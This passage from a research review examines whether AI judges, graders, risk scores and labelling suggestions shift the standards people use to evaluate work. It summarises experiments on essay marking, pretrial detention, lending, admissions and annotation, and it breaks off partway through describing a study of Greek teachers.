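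Researchers who analyse interviews and other texts face a similar problem when they draw up a codebook, the list of categories they use to label passages. *SCALE* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that a second model would catch the faults in a list drafted by the first. It had LLM agents discuss and revise codebooks, and the agents added clarifications and examples but tended to leave the categories alone. In one codebook with twelve emotions, the agents defended all twelve in every round, while human experts dropped two because they overlapped. This example is about removing categories, but a model that accepts the existing ones also seems unlikely to be good at finding missing ones.

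The participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) thought that LLMs could help by proposing alternative codes. They also worried that people would agree with a code "without being analytical", and that models would produce so many codes that checking them would become a burden. Nobody measured how often people agreed too readily. One precaution is to keep the researchers' list separate from the LLM's at first, as in *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), where an LLM found its own set of themes and the researchers merged in only the relevant ones.

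### Rewriting criteria to suit an AI judge

After merging the themes, *Beyond the Townhall* repeatedly refined the definitions until an LLM could reliably apply them as intended. An AI can influence criteria in this way even when people write the first draft, because people have a reason to rewrite any criterion it applies badly.

In the EvalAssist study by Ashktorab and colleagues, fifteen practitioners at one company wrote criteria for judging article summaries, a chatbot's answers and an email about an office party. An LLM judge applied the criteria and explained its verdicts, and participants could revise the criteria and run the judge again until they were satisfied. They did each task twice, once with the outputs scored one at a time and once with them compared in pairs.

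The criteria they wrote varied widely. When asked to judge whether the party email was inclusive, some participants required it to mention many cultures' holidays, while others required it to mention none. One took inclusivity to be about money and set a $40 limit on gifts. The criteria would presumably have varied less if the tool had offered everyone the same definition at the start, but Ashktorab and colleagues did not test this.

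When participants scored outputs one at a time, their most common revision was to make a definition more specific (37% of changes), followed by switching to a different AI judge (18%). For example, one person who had asked for an inclusive email added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". Repeated changes like this could produce criteria that suited one example but failed on others, such as a criterion for article summaries that names a particular dress and its auction price.

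Other participants kept their criteria very general and left the LLM to decide what "inclusive" or "best" meant. If they listed their criteria before and after using the tool, the lists would show no change, even if they had come to accept the LLM's idea of inclusivity.

Some participants changed their expected verdicts to match the AI's, often because its explanations convinced them. One wrote that the AI judge "was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". That participant was checking whether answers agreed with a reference document, so the AI may have pointed out a mistake. But no document can settle whether an email is inclusive, so a person who changes her mind about that could be deferring to the AI on one email or revising what she means by the word. Another participant was not persuaded, and complained that the model was "opinionated" and did not enforce the criteria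 it had been given.

Participants also revised less than these examples may suggest. Fifteen people did six tasks each, for a total of 90 tasks, and ran 131 evaluations. If every task had at least one evaluation, at most 41 tasks had more than one. In the remaining tasks, at least 49 of the 90, people settled on criteria they had tried only once.

EvalAssist also offers a catalogue of ready-made criteria, and Ashktorab and colleagues reported in 2025 that more than 700 people in the company had used the tool. A gap in this shared catalogue could affect the evaluations of everyone who starts from it, not just one person's.

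### Criteria people already held

The best argument for suggested criteria is that people often can't list on demand everything they care about. Shankar and colleagues noted delight when EvalGen suggested a criterion that a participant had struggled to put into words. Recognising a criterion is usually easier than recalling it. A teacher who has always disliked badly sourced essays might leave sources off her rubric and be glad when an assistant mentions them.

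People also omit things when they work alone. Choi and colleagues' two unaided experts found 27 topics between them, but one missed 13 of these and the other missed 6. Some of those gaps may reflect the interviews they were assigned. Still, it is fair to compare an assistant's list with the one a person would have written without it, which may have more gaps or different ones.

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI feedback on rubrics that people wrote themselves. Thirty-six people at a university each received either written comments, scores from a "rubric of rubrics", or those scores with explanations and suggested changes. The rubric of rubrics assesses whether the criteria suit the task, whether the score levels are distinct, and how clear the wording is. One participant valued it for checking whether three criteria covered everything that mattered. Another had not noticed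 an overlap in the rubric and said, "I only thought about it when they mentioned it."

Rubrics written with explained feedback scored highest, at 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for scores alone and 78.4 for written comments. However, an LLM gave these marks using the same sort of rubric for judging rubrics as the feedback tool, so some participants may have learned to write rubrics to suit that marking. A different scoring method showed a similar advantage (83.1 against 77.4 and 76.8), which makes that less likely to be the whole explanation, though this method also used an LLM. Two writing tutors compared the LLM's marking with their own, but only on essays. All three groups had AI feedback, so the experiment can't show whether any of them wrote better rubrics than they would have unaided.

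People who accept a suggested criterion may find it hard to say whether they already held it, since it will seem obviously right either way. Their earlier judgements are a better guide. Suppose the teacher once marked pairs of essays that were equally original and clear but differed in their use of sources. If she consistently gave the better-sourced essay the higher mark, she already gave sources some weight, and the assistant only helped her name the criterion. If sources made no difference to her marks until the assistant mentioned them, and she marked essays down for them afterwards, she got the criterion from the assistant. This check requires judgements made before the suggestion. In the EvalGen study, only two participants graded before seeing suggestions, and five to ten verdicts of good or bad are too few to show what either of them valued.

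## Which features come to count more

An AI assistant could change how much weight a teacher gives each criterion, even if her list of criteria stays the same. This can happen only if the assistant weights the criteria differently from her and she adopts some of its weights, not just its verdicts.

### What AI markers reward

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports a test of three leading AI systems on more than 750 psychology degree essays from three UK universities. The systems included the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026. They gave essays the same degree class (first, 2:1, 2:2 and so on) as the human examiners between 35% and 65% of the time. Unlike the examiners, all three were too sensitive to style and gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences.

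Longer essays often contain more, so marks can rise with length even if the marker gives length itself no weight. This is less likely to be the full explanation here, because the AI systems and the examiners marked the same essays. But the AI systems may have given more credit than the examiners did for covering many points, and longer essays tend to cover more. One way to check would be to pad an essay without adding content, then have the same system mark both versions.

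The systems also gave lower marks than examiners did to the essays the examiners thought best, and higher marks to those they thought weakest. Some of this would happen with any second marker. An essay gets a top mark partly because it suits that particular examiner, so a colleague will on average mark it a little lower, and the weakest essays a little higher. The AI systems have an unusual standard only if they mark closer to the middle than a second human examiner would.

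Language models seem to avoid extreme marks when they rate performance, much as company managers do when they rate their staff. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies on a five-point scale. It gave about 60% of them the middle rating. When the instructions said to give a 1 to the worst fifth, it gave a 1 to only 0.2%.

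The model's ratings also depended on how many executives it rated at once. In groups of five, the ratings were more spread out, though still only 0.8% of executives received a 1 under the same instructions. On the ordinary scale, the average rating was about 0.2 points higher when the model rated executives in groups rather than one at a time. Because the model is more lenient in one format than another, it is harder to say what standard its users would drift toward.

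Bunching marks in the middle is different from valuing one criterion above another. Take the grader from the two-essay example, who weights originality at 0.6 and clarity at 0.4, and suppose she starts pulling every overall score S halfway toward 6, so that she reports

6 + 0.5 × (S − 6)

A regression on her scores would now give weights of 0.3 for originality and 0.2 for clarity. Both have halved, but originality still counts 1.5 times as much as clarity, so she still ranks the essays in the same order. If she picked up an assistant's preference for polished sentences, the ratio between the weights would change.

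In another of Rilke and Sliwka's tests, the model rated online workers using the same noisy measurements of their output that human raters had received. Its ratings were much more accurate than the humans' and came close to the best estimates possible from the data. Unlike the model, the human raters were lenient when they knew that a worker's bonus depended on the rating. A rater whose ratings moved toward the model's on that task would become more accurate.

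The University of Cambridge researchers suggest using AI as a "second pair of eyes" on marking, with a human always deciding the final mark. If the AI's mark differed greatly from the examiner's, the examiner would look again. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it would also repeatedly draw examiners' attention to essays with features that had raised the AI's mark but not their own.

### How much risk should count

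An experiment with a tool much simpler than an AI assistant comes close to measuring whether people adopt the weight a tool gives to a feature. Judges deciding whether to jail a defendant until trial must weigh the defendant's liberty against the risk that he will miss the trial or commit a crime. Many American courts give judges a statistical estimate of that risk, called a risk assessment. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether such an estimate changes only people's beliefs about the risk, as its supporters assume, or also how much the risk counts in their decisions.

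A change in how much a feature counts is hard to tell apart from a change in someone's estimate of that feature. If someone sees a risk assessment and jails a defendant she would otherwise have released, she may now think he is more dangerous, or she may have become less willing to accept the same risk.

Green and Chen analysed the responses of 2,140 laypeople in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. About half worked on pretrial detention and the rest on government loans for home improvements, which involve weighing the risk that an applicant won't repay against the aim of helping people on low incomes. In each setting, half the participants saw a risk assessment for every case, given as a percentage without a recommended decision.

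Three-quarters of the participants each made 30 yes-or-no decisions. The rest instead estimated the risk for 40 people and earned a bonus for accuracy. Green and Chen kept the tasks separate because asking people to estimate a risk before deciding would itself have drawn their attention to risk. To approximate what the decision-makers believed about the risk for each defendant or applicant, they averaged the estimates from people who had seen the same information.

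For the pretrial decisions, they fitted a model of the form

log odds of detention = a + b·r + shown × (c + d·r)

where r is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and "shown" is 1 for people who saw the risk assessment and 0 for everyone else. The model also allows for differences between participants, between cases and over the course of the task. It has the same structure as the regression that Zhang and colleagues used to look for changes in scientists' weights. The coefficient b is the weight on risk without the assessment, and d is the change in that weight when people see it. The coefficient c shifts decisions by the same amount at every level of risk, much as a change of threshold would. For loans, the outcome is rejection instead of detention.

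| | Weight on risk without the assessment (b) | Shift at every level of risk (c) | Change in the weight on risk (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial detention | 0.60 | −1.14 | +0.27 |
| Loans | 0.60 | +0.74 | +0.05 (not significant) |

In the pretrial setting, perceived risk counted for more when people saw the assessment. Every extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by e^0.87 = 2.39 with the assessment, compared with e^0.60 = 1.82 without it. People who saw the assessment were also more lenient toward low-risk defendants (the negative shift c). The two effects cancel where 0.27r = 1.14, at a perceived risk of about 42%. The chance of detention was 6.3 percentage points lower with the assessment at a perceived risk of 30%, and 8.7 points higher at 60%.

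Seeing the assessment made people who decided on loans more cautious overall, but not more sensitive to differences in risk. It multiplied the odds of rejection by 2.09 at any given perceived risk. When the perceived risk was 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% from someone who had not seen the assessment and 18.8% from someone who had.

Green and Chen simulated the pretrial decisions twice to find out how these changes affected racial disparities. The first simulation changed only people's risk estimates, and the second also changed how they weighed risk. The gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 percentage points in the first and 7.5 in the second. Black defendants have higher measured risk on average, which Green and Chen attribute to past and present discrimination, so putting more weight on risk tends to widen the gap.

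But the same change in weighing lowered detention rates for both groups, by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants. It also brought decisions slightly closer to what the defendants had gone on to do. Even with that greater accuracy, people could disagree about whether the change was good, depending on whether they mainly wanted fewer people in jail or equal treatment.

Participants did not seem to notice the change. Risk counted for more in the decisions of those who had seen the assessment, but afterwards they expressed slightly less support than the others for basing decisions on risk. The two groups gave similar answers when asked how much priority decision-makers should give to risk and other considerations. A questionnaire about priorities would therefore have missed the change, or even suggested the opposite.

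All of this depends on whether the average estimates reflect what the decision-makers believed. In the loans setting, seeing the assessment reduced the average risk estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the decision-makers rejected about as many applicants with it (23.1%) as without it (22.1%). Green and Chen take this to mean that the decision-makers also saw less risk but became less willing to tolerate it. But only the people estimating risk earned a bonus for accuracy, so the decision-makers may have paid less attention to the assessment. If they still believed that the average risk was near 38.5%, their standard may not have changed. They can't have ignored the assessment completely, though, because the applicants whose estimated risk fell furthest tended to gain the most from it.

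The pretrial result has a related weakness. Decision-makers' beliefs about a defendant vary around the average, which makes the estimated weight on risk smaller than the true one. A shared score probably brings those beliefs closer together, which would raise the estimated weight even if nobody cared more about risk. Green and Chen say their data rule out a similar explanation, that the assessment made people more confident in their estimates. The loans result is also somewhat reassuring, because the weight hardly rose there even though the assessment changed people's estimates much more. Still, some of the pretrial increase could come from the method.

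A risk assessment doesn't account for liberty or the harm that jail does, so someone who gives risk more weight moves toward the tool's narrower standard. But participants saw the assessment for every decision and never judged cases without it afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept giving risk more weight.

### Predictions with explanations

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested people after removing the AI. It compared predictions alone with predictions that came with an explanation, a list of how much each feature of the case had raised or lowered the prediction. Such a list comes close to showing users the system's weights.

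In the first of two experiments, 607 laypeople played an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money and can keep them or lend them to a borrower, who then has 30 units. The borrower can keep everything or repay enough to leave the investor with 20. Before deciding, the investor sees ten facts about the borrower, such as how patient, competitive or agreeable they are. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

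Each participant made ten decisions alone, twenty with an AI system's predictions, and then ten more alone about the same borrowers as in the first round. A random half of the participants also saw explanations in the middle round. Bauer and colleagues gave no feedback between decisions, so participants could not find out for themselves which traits mattered. The researchers inferred the weight participants put on each trait from the pattern of their investments.

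Predictions alone did not significantly change the weights people used in the last round, but explanations did. The table shows the changes that explanations caused for three of the traits, beyond any effect of the predictions.

| Trait | What the explanations showed | Change in weight while people saw the explanations | Change in weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Borrower much less likely to repay | +240.0% | +148.6% |
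| Patience | Borrower much more likely to repay | +94.6% | +59.4% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −44.7% | No significant change |

The percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because people initially put much less weight on competitiveness and patience than on agreeableness. The difference between the last two columns is more informative. Participants relied less on agreeableness while they could see from the explanations that it hardly mattered, but went back to treating it as important once the explanations were gone. They kept the new weights only for the two traits where the explanations agreed with what they already believed.

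The changes made people's decisions worse. In the first round, both groups made the more profitable choice about 60% of the time. In the last round, the rate was 56.5% for people who had seen explanations and 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. Much of the harm came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. Participants had been wary of these borrowers from the start, and the explanations made them warier. When the system predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, people with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without them. The prediction already accounted for the borrower's competitiveness, so people with explanations were in effect counting it twice.

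The second experiment had a group with no AI at all, and its 153 participants worked in the German property industry. They estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne that differed in only three ways: the city, whether there was a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. Before and after the main task, each participant used sliders to state how many euros each feature added or took away. Bauer and colleagues could therefore measure beliefs directly. They describe the change as

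belief afterwards = α × belief before + (1 − α) × explanation

where α is how firmly a person holds on to the old belief. If an agent thought a balcony added €200, the explanation said €600, and α were 0.75, she would end up at €300.

Participants with no AI changed their beliefs by an average of €166, and those who saw only predictions by €165. Both changes may be just random variation. Participants who saw explanations changed their beliefs by €299. Their later beliefs depended about 25 percentage points less on their earlier beliefs than the other groups' did, and about 25 points more on the explanations.

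Bauer and colleagues also found confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already thinks. They counted an explanation as confirming if it agreed with the person about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. Confirming explanations influenced later beliefs about 50% more than contradicting ones. For beliefs held with high confidence, the estimated influence was 0.446 for a confirming explanation and 0.145 for a contradicting one. For beliefs held with low confidence, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

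Finally, without help, participants priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different housing market. Their average estimates depended on the district's share of Green voters.

| | Low share of Green voters | High share of Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,752 | 5,231 | +479 |
| Predictions only | 5,141 | 4,600 | −541 |
| Predictions with explanations | 3,140 | 6,092 | +2,952 |

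According to the explanations, a high share of Green voters added about €650 in Frankfurt and Cologne, and a low share took off about €610, a difference of roughly €1,260. Participants applied more than twice that difference in Chemnitz, where they had no evidence that the pattern held. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each person priced only one Chemnitz apartment and the groups were small. For districts with many Green voters, the effect was significant only at the looser 10% level. The accuracy of the estimates did not differ significantly between the groups. But the participants who had most changed their beliefs about Green voters accounted for the effect, which suggests that they applied those beliefs in Chemnitz.

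These findings suggest that two teachers could use the same assistant and end up further apart in how they judge work. Suppose an assistant regularly praises complex sentences. A teacher who already takes them as a sign of ability might give them more weight, while a colleague who finds them pretentious might hardly change. Bauer and colleagues warn of a similar effect in lending, where decisions could come to depend more on which loan officer handled the application.

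However, neither Green and Chen's experiment nor Bauer and colleagues' shows a lasting change in what people value. Green and Chen studied how much weight people give to liberty against risk, a question that more data could not settle, but they did not have participants make further judgments without the AI afterwards. Bauer and colleagues did include a later round without the AI, but they studied beliefs about facts, such as whether a borrower repays and what an apartment costs.

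### Scores in admissions offices and courts

Evidence from people doing their real jobs suggests weaker effects. The largest experiment took place at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used the university's past decisions to build two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate, but they were trained on slightly different years of data and often gave the same applicant different scores. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random.

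The two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants, by about two points on average. Among these applicants, the admission rate was about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently when the scores were further apart. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions hardly depended on which score the officers saw.

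Because so few applicants are admitted, though, even a small effect could matter to them, and the result doesn't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and an increase of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. Lee and colleagues also point out that the result could mean either that officers gave the score little weight or that they relied on it but ignored small differences.

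The experiment, though large, provides limited evidence about drift. Every officer saw scores throughout, so there was no comparison group without them. If months of seeing scores had led all the officers to give more weight to the features that raised those scores, both halves of the experiment would have shifted together, and the difference between them would still have been close to zero. The models were also trained on the university's own decisions, so their standard was probably close to the officers' from the start.

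Courts have used risk scores for longer. Lee and colleagues summarise a study of felony sentencing in Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, so judges did use the scores. But they were lenient with young defendants, whose scores were often high, and they relied on the scores less over time. If judges had been slowly adopting the tool's standard, one would expect their reliance to grow, or at least not decline. A judge who had fully adopted the tool's weights might no longer need to look at the score, but her sentences would still match it.

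*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessments and judges, covers the first randomised trial of a risk assessment tool in court. The trial, with a sample of 1,891, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use for pretrial decisions. Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendations 70% of the time, though they would often have made the same decision without it. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it. Comparing error rates could still miss a change in how judges reach their decisions if they became harsher toward some defendants and more lenient toward others.

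Judges who resist a tool keep applying their own criteria, which are not necessarily better and may be biased. A Kentucky reform set default bail recommendations based on risk scores. A study by Alex Albright, which Lee and colleagues cite, found that judges overrode these recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded discussions to examine what people do with a score when they see it, which studies of outcomes leave open. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county had just introduced a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be taken into care within two years, and it randomly chose which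 teams could see the score. The transcripts cover 207 reports.

The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or didn't account for the circumstances. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score. They found no opposition to the tool on principle, so the caseworkers seem to have kept their criteria because they thought the scores added little. Because the tool was so new, the recordings can't show whether months of seeing scores would have changed what the caseworkers thought made a case serious.

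### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Expertise can't be the whole explanation. The laypeople in the experiments had no settled standard to defend, but Bauer and colleagues' property professionals changed their beliefs too. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in invented cases. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. This shows that a risk assessment can influence experienced professionals, although the experiment couldn't establish whether it changed the judges' estimates of risk or the weight they gave to risk.

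Real stakes and institutional norms may matter more. An admissions officer makes decisions that affect applicants' futures, has essays and recommendation letters to read, and works in an office that treats the score as a rough guide to where to look first. A participant on Mechanical Turk has only a short profile and a percentage, so the percentage is a large share of the available information. Lee and colleagues suggest that such features of the admissions process limited the score's influence, but they did not vary these features, so their experiment can't show which ones made the difference.

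Effects in the laboratory are not always large either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which people who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers measured. Most of the field studies count decisions or errors, and these totals can stay nearly the same even when people weigh features differently. In Green and Chen's pretrial setting, the overall detention rate fell only from 44.5% to 42.1% when people saw the assessment, because harsher treatment of high-risk defendants partly offset more lenient treatment of low-risk ones. In the loans setting, the rejection rate did not change significantly. A researcher who counted only rejections would have concluded that the assessment made no difference, which may be correct given the doubts about the loans result.

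The reverse mistake is also possible. A Virginia judge who sentenced a defendant more harshly after seeing a high risk score may have believed the score, and courts do not normally record how risky a judge thought a defendant was.

Nearly all of these tools predict a single outcome, such as missing a trial or repaying a loan, and show the user a number, at most with a list of contributing features. A conversational grading assistant can propose a mark, explain the essay's strengths and weaknesses, and defend its opinion when the teacher objects. Evidence about risk scores may therefore understate the effect such an assistant can have, particularly as Bauer and colleagues found lasting changes only when people saw reasons. But those reasons showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Written comments don't give such amounts, so a teacher would have to infer the assistant's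 weights from what it praises and how often.

In the University of Cambridge study, the AI systems wrote three to eight times as much feedback on each essay as the original examiners had. When the researchers kept the AI feedback to a similar length, staff and students found it hard to tell it from the examiners'. A teacher could therefore read an assistant's comments much as she would a colleague's, without noticing that they favour style.

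Hiring is a closer comparison than bail. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kyra Wilson and colleagues whose title states that biased recommendations from language models "alter human decision making". But people could be deferring to the model on individual candidates without changing their criteria.

The Colorado caseworkers mainly noticed extreme risk scores, and language models seem to give few extreme marks. If graders treat marks as the caseworkers treated risk scores, an assistant's comments may influence them more than its marks. A teacher may pass over another mark near the middle of the scale but still read the paragraph below it about the essay's sophisticated vocabulary.

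## Suggested scores and labels

Many evaluation tools show only a verdict, such as a mark out of 10 or a label for a passage of text, which the person then confirms or changes. The person doesn't see the criteria behind the verdict, so any effect on their own standard would probably have to build up over several cases.

### From a suggested score to a precedent

This could happen through memory. A grader sees the assistant's score for an essay and settles on a score between that one and her own. Later she remembers the essay as deserving the score she gave it. When she grades a similar essay, she bases its score on the one she remembers, even if she is now grading alone.

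When the grader in the earlier example saw the assistant's 5.0 for essay A, her own score fell from 7.0 to 6.3, which is 35% of the way. Suppose the assistant's 8.0 for essay B moves her 6.0 by the same share of the distance:

6.0 + 0.35 × (8.0 − 6.0) = 6.7

Her threshold is still 6.5, so she now fails A and passes B. A researcher who inferred her weights from these two scores would get 0.46 for originality and 0.54 for clarity. The researcher might conclude that her standard had changed, although the suggested scores may only have anchored her.

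Her standard moves only if the adjusted scores affect later ones. Suppose essay C is as original and as clumsy as A, so her old weights would give it 7.0. She remembers A as a 6.3 and averages that memory with her fresh assessment of C. She gives C a 6.65, although nobody suggested a score for it. In general,

change in a later unaided score = r × k × (suggestion − own score)

where k is how far she moves toward suggestions (0.35 here) and r is how much she relies on remembered scores (0.5). For essay C, the change is 0.5 × 0.35 × (−2) = −0.35. Because r and k multiply, suggestions can strongly affect the scores she gives today and still leave her standard alone, as long as she judges each essay afresh.

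Researchers have often tested whether people adjust their judgments toward a suggestion. The experiments on ratings, labels and marks described below did not test whether people remember the adjusted judgments as precedents or match later cases to them. An experiment with a later unaided phase, such as *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, can detect a lasting change, but that change may not come from remembered cases. Researchers could test for precedents by giving graders misleading suggestions for one kind of essay, then checking whether their later unaided scores shift only for that kind.

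### Rating a programme after watching it

People adjust their ratings toward a suggested one even when they have just seen all of what they are rating. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on recommender systems, which predict how much a customer will like a film or product. In two of the experiments, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them. Their ratings moved toward the rating the system had displayed, in proportion to how far the researchers had altered that rating.

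Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, explains in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* that displayed ratings have this effect even when they are random.

Adomavicius and colleagues describe a viewer's preference for a programme as "constructed", meaning that she works out a rating when someone asks for one instead of recalling one she already has. A teacher who has to turn her impression of an essay into a mark out of 10 is probably doing something similar.

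The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the displayed rating alone did not cause the effect, so participants may have treated the rating as evidence about the programme. Participants rated the programme straight after viewing, so the experiments can't show whether they would have rated it differently a month later.

The effect of a suggested score is hard to remove from ratings afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting the ratings with an algorithm works poorly, most likely because the size of the effect varies between users and between items. It recommends preventing the effect when collecting the ratings, and finds that some screen designs do this better than others. An exam board would face the same difficulty if it tried to remove an assistant's influence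 from finished marks.

### Labelling community conversations

Suggestions may influence people more when several answers are defensible. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara asked crowdworkers which themes applied to excerpts from recorded community conversations. They used two datasets of 200 excerpts each. The main one came from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions, and had 20 possible labels, such as "Getting back to normal". The other came from conversations in Boston before the 2021 mayoral election, and had 41 labels. In all, 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one condition.

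Control groups worked without suggestions. The other annotators saw labels from a language model in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or highlighting on the suggested options. The researchers tested all three forms on the New York excerpts with labels from GPT-4. They then repeated the "Suggested tags" list with labels from Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4's labels for the Boston excerpts.

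The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York excerpts that the annotators also chose. The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting produced the highest rate of unanimous agreement, at 38%. Uptake of Llama's suggestions was smaller but still large, with 65% of its labels chosen by at least three of the five annotators. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

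The suggestions also changed how common each theme seemed. A majority of annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with GPT-4's plain list. Someone using the labels to study why people got vaccinated would have found this reason rare without the suggestions, but at least as common as wanting to get back to normal with them.

Annotators did not work faster with suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without help and between 66 and 91 seconds with it. Only the assisted groups had to answer a question about the quality of the suggestions, which may account for some of the extra time. In the New York experiments, the assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They did no better on questions that checked their basic understanding, but these were easy,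 and nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed on the answers.

Schroeder and colleagues then measured how good the models would appear to be if a developer used the assisted labels as the correct answers. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

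Suppose a model applies a label to 20 excerpts and unaided annotators apply it to 10, and 5 excerpts get it from both. The model's precision is 5/20, its recall is 5/10 and its F1 is 0.33. If annotators who saw the model's suggestions apply the label to 18 excerpts, including 16 that the model also labeled, F1 rises to 0.84.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's largest rise was on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for discussion of a post-pandemic future stayed at 0.81. The models' own labels were identical in both calculations, so the apparent improvement came entirely from differences in the annotators' labels. If a developer also used the assisted labels as training data, the next model would learn from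 them.

Schroeder and colleagues found that the two models agreed with each other more (average F1 of 0.62) than either did with unaided people. Graders who use assistants from different companies might therefore still shift their judgments in similar directions.

The experiment doesn't show why people accepted so many suggestions. Unaided annotators had 20 labels to consider for each excerpt and may have overlooked some that they would have accepted if reminded. Some annotators who saw suggestions may have deferred to them. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may apply a label such as health education differently from the way people do. An annotator who adopted GPT-4's usage would have changed her standard by reinterpreting a criterion. But no one labelled more excerpts alone after seeing suggestions, so the results can't show whether anyone did this.

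### Who corrects a wrong suggestion

People differ in how readily they reject a suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this using a task with correct answers. In the study, 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures against ten tables from company reports. The researchers labelled each figure as coming from an AI, but they had chosen all the figures themselves to control the errors.

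The experiment randomly varied three features of the task. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. Half began with three correct suggestions and the other half with three wrong ones. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus for accuracy in the top 10%.

Having to type in a correction made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to type anything, and a regression with controls found no significant difference. The extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for rejecting a figure, whatever they thought of the AI's standard. Their ability to tell right figures from wrong ones seems to have changed little. Similarly, if a grading tool required a written reason for changing a mark but not for accepting one, teachers might agree with it more often, and it could look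 as if their standards had drifted toward the assistant's.

Neither the bonus nor the opening suggestions had a clear effect. Beck and colleagues offer two explanations for the result on opening suggestions. People may have arrived with firm opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change, or they may have checked each figure afresh. Checking afresh would count against the idea that early verdicts become precedents, at least in a short task with fixed rules. But Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may be too few to reveal effects that develop over time.

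Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more negative attitudes caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways. If people who like AI accept more of its verdicts, they also have more adjusted cases to remember. Any drift might then occur mostly among them, and an average over all graders could understate the drift in this group.

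Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to see. This last kind of error is closest to a mistaken standard, because the figure is in the table but doesn't meet the definitions. However, everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so people might have misapplied the definitions just as often without them.

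### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, either too harsh for four correct answers, which deserved an 8, or too lenient for one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed it to either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

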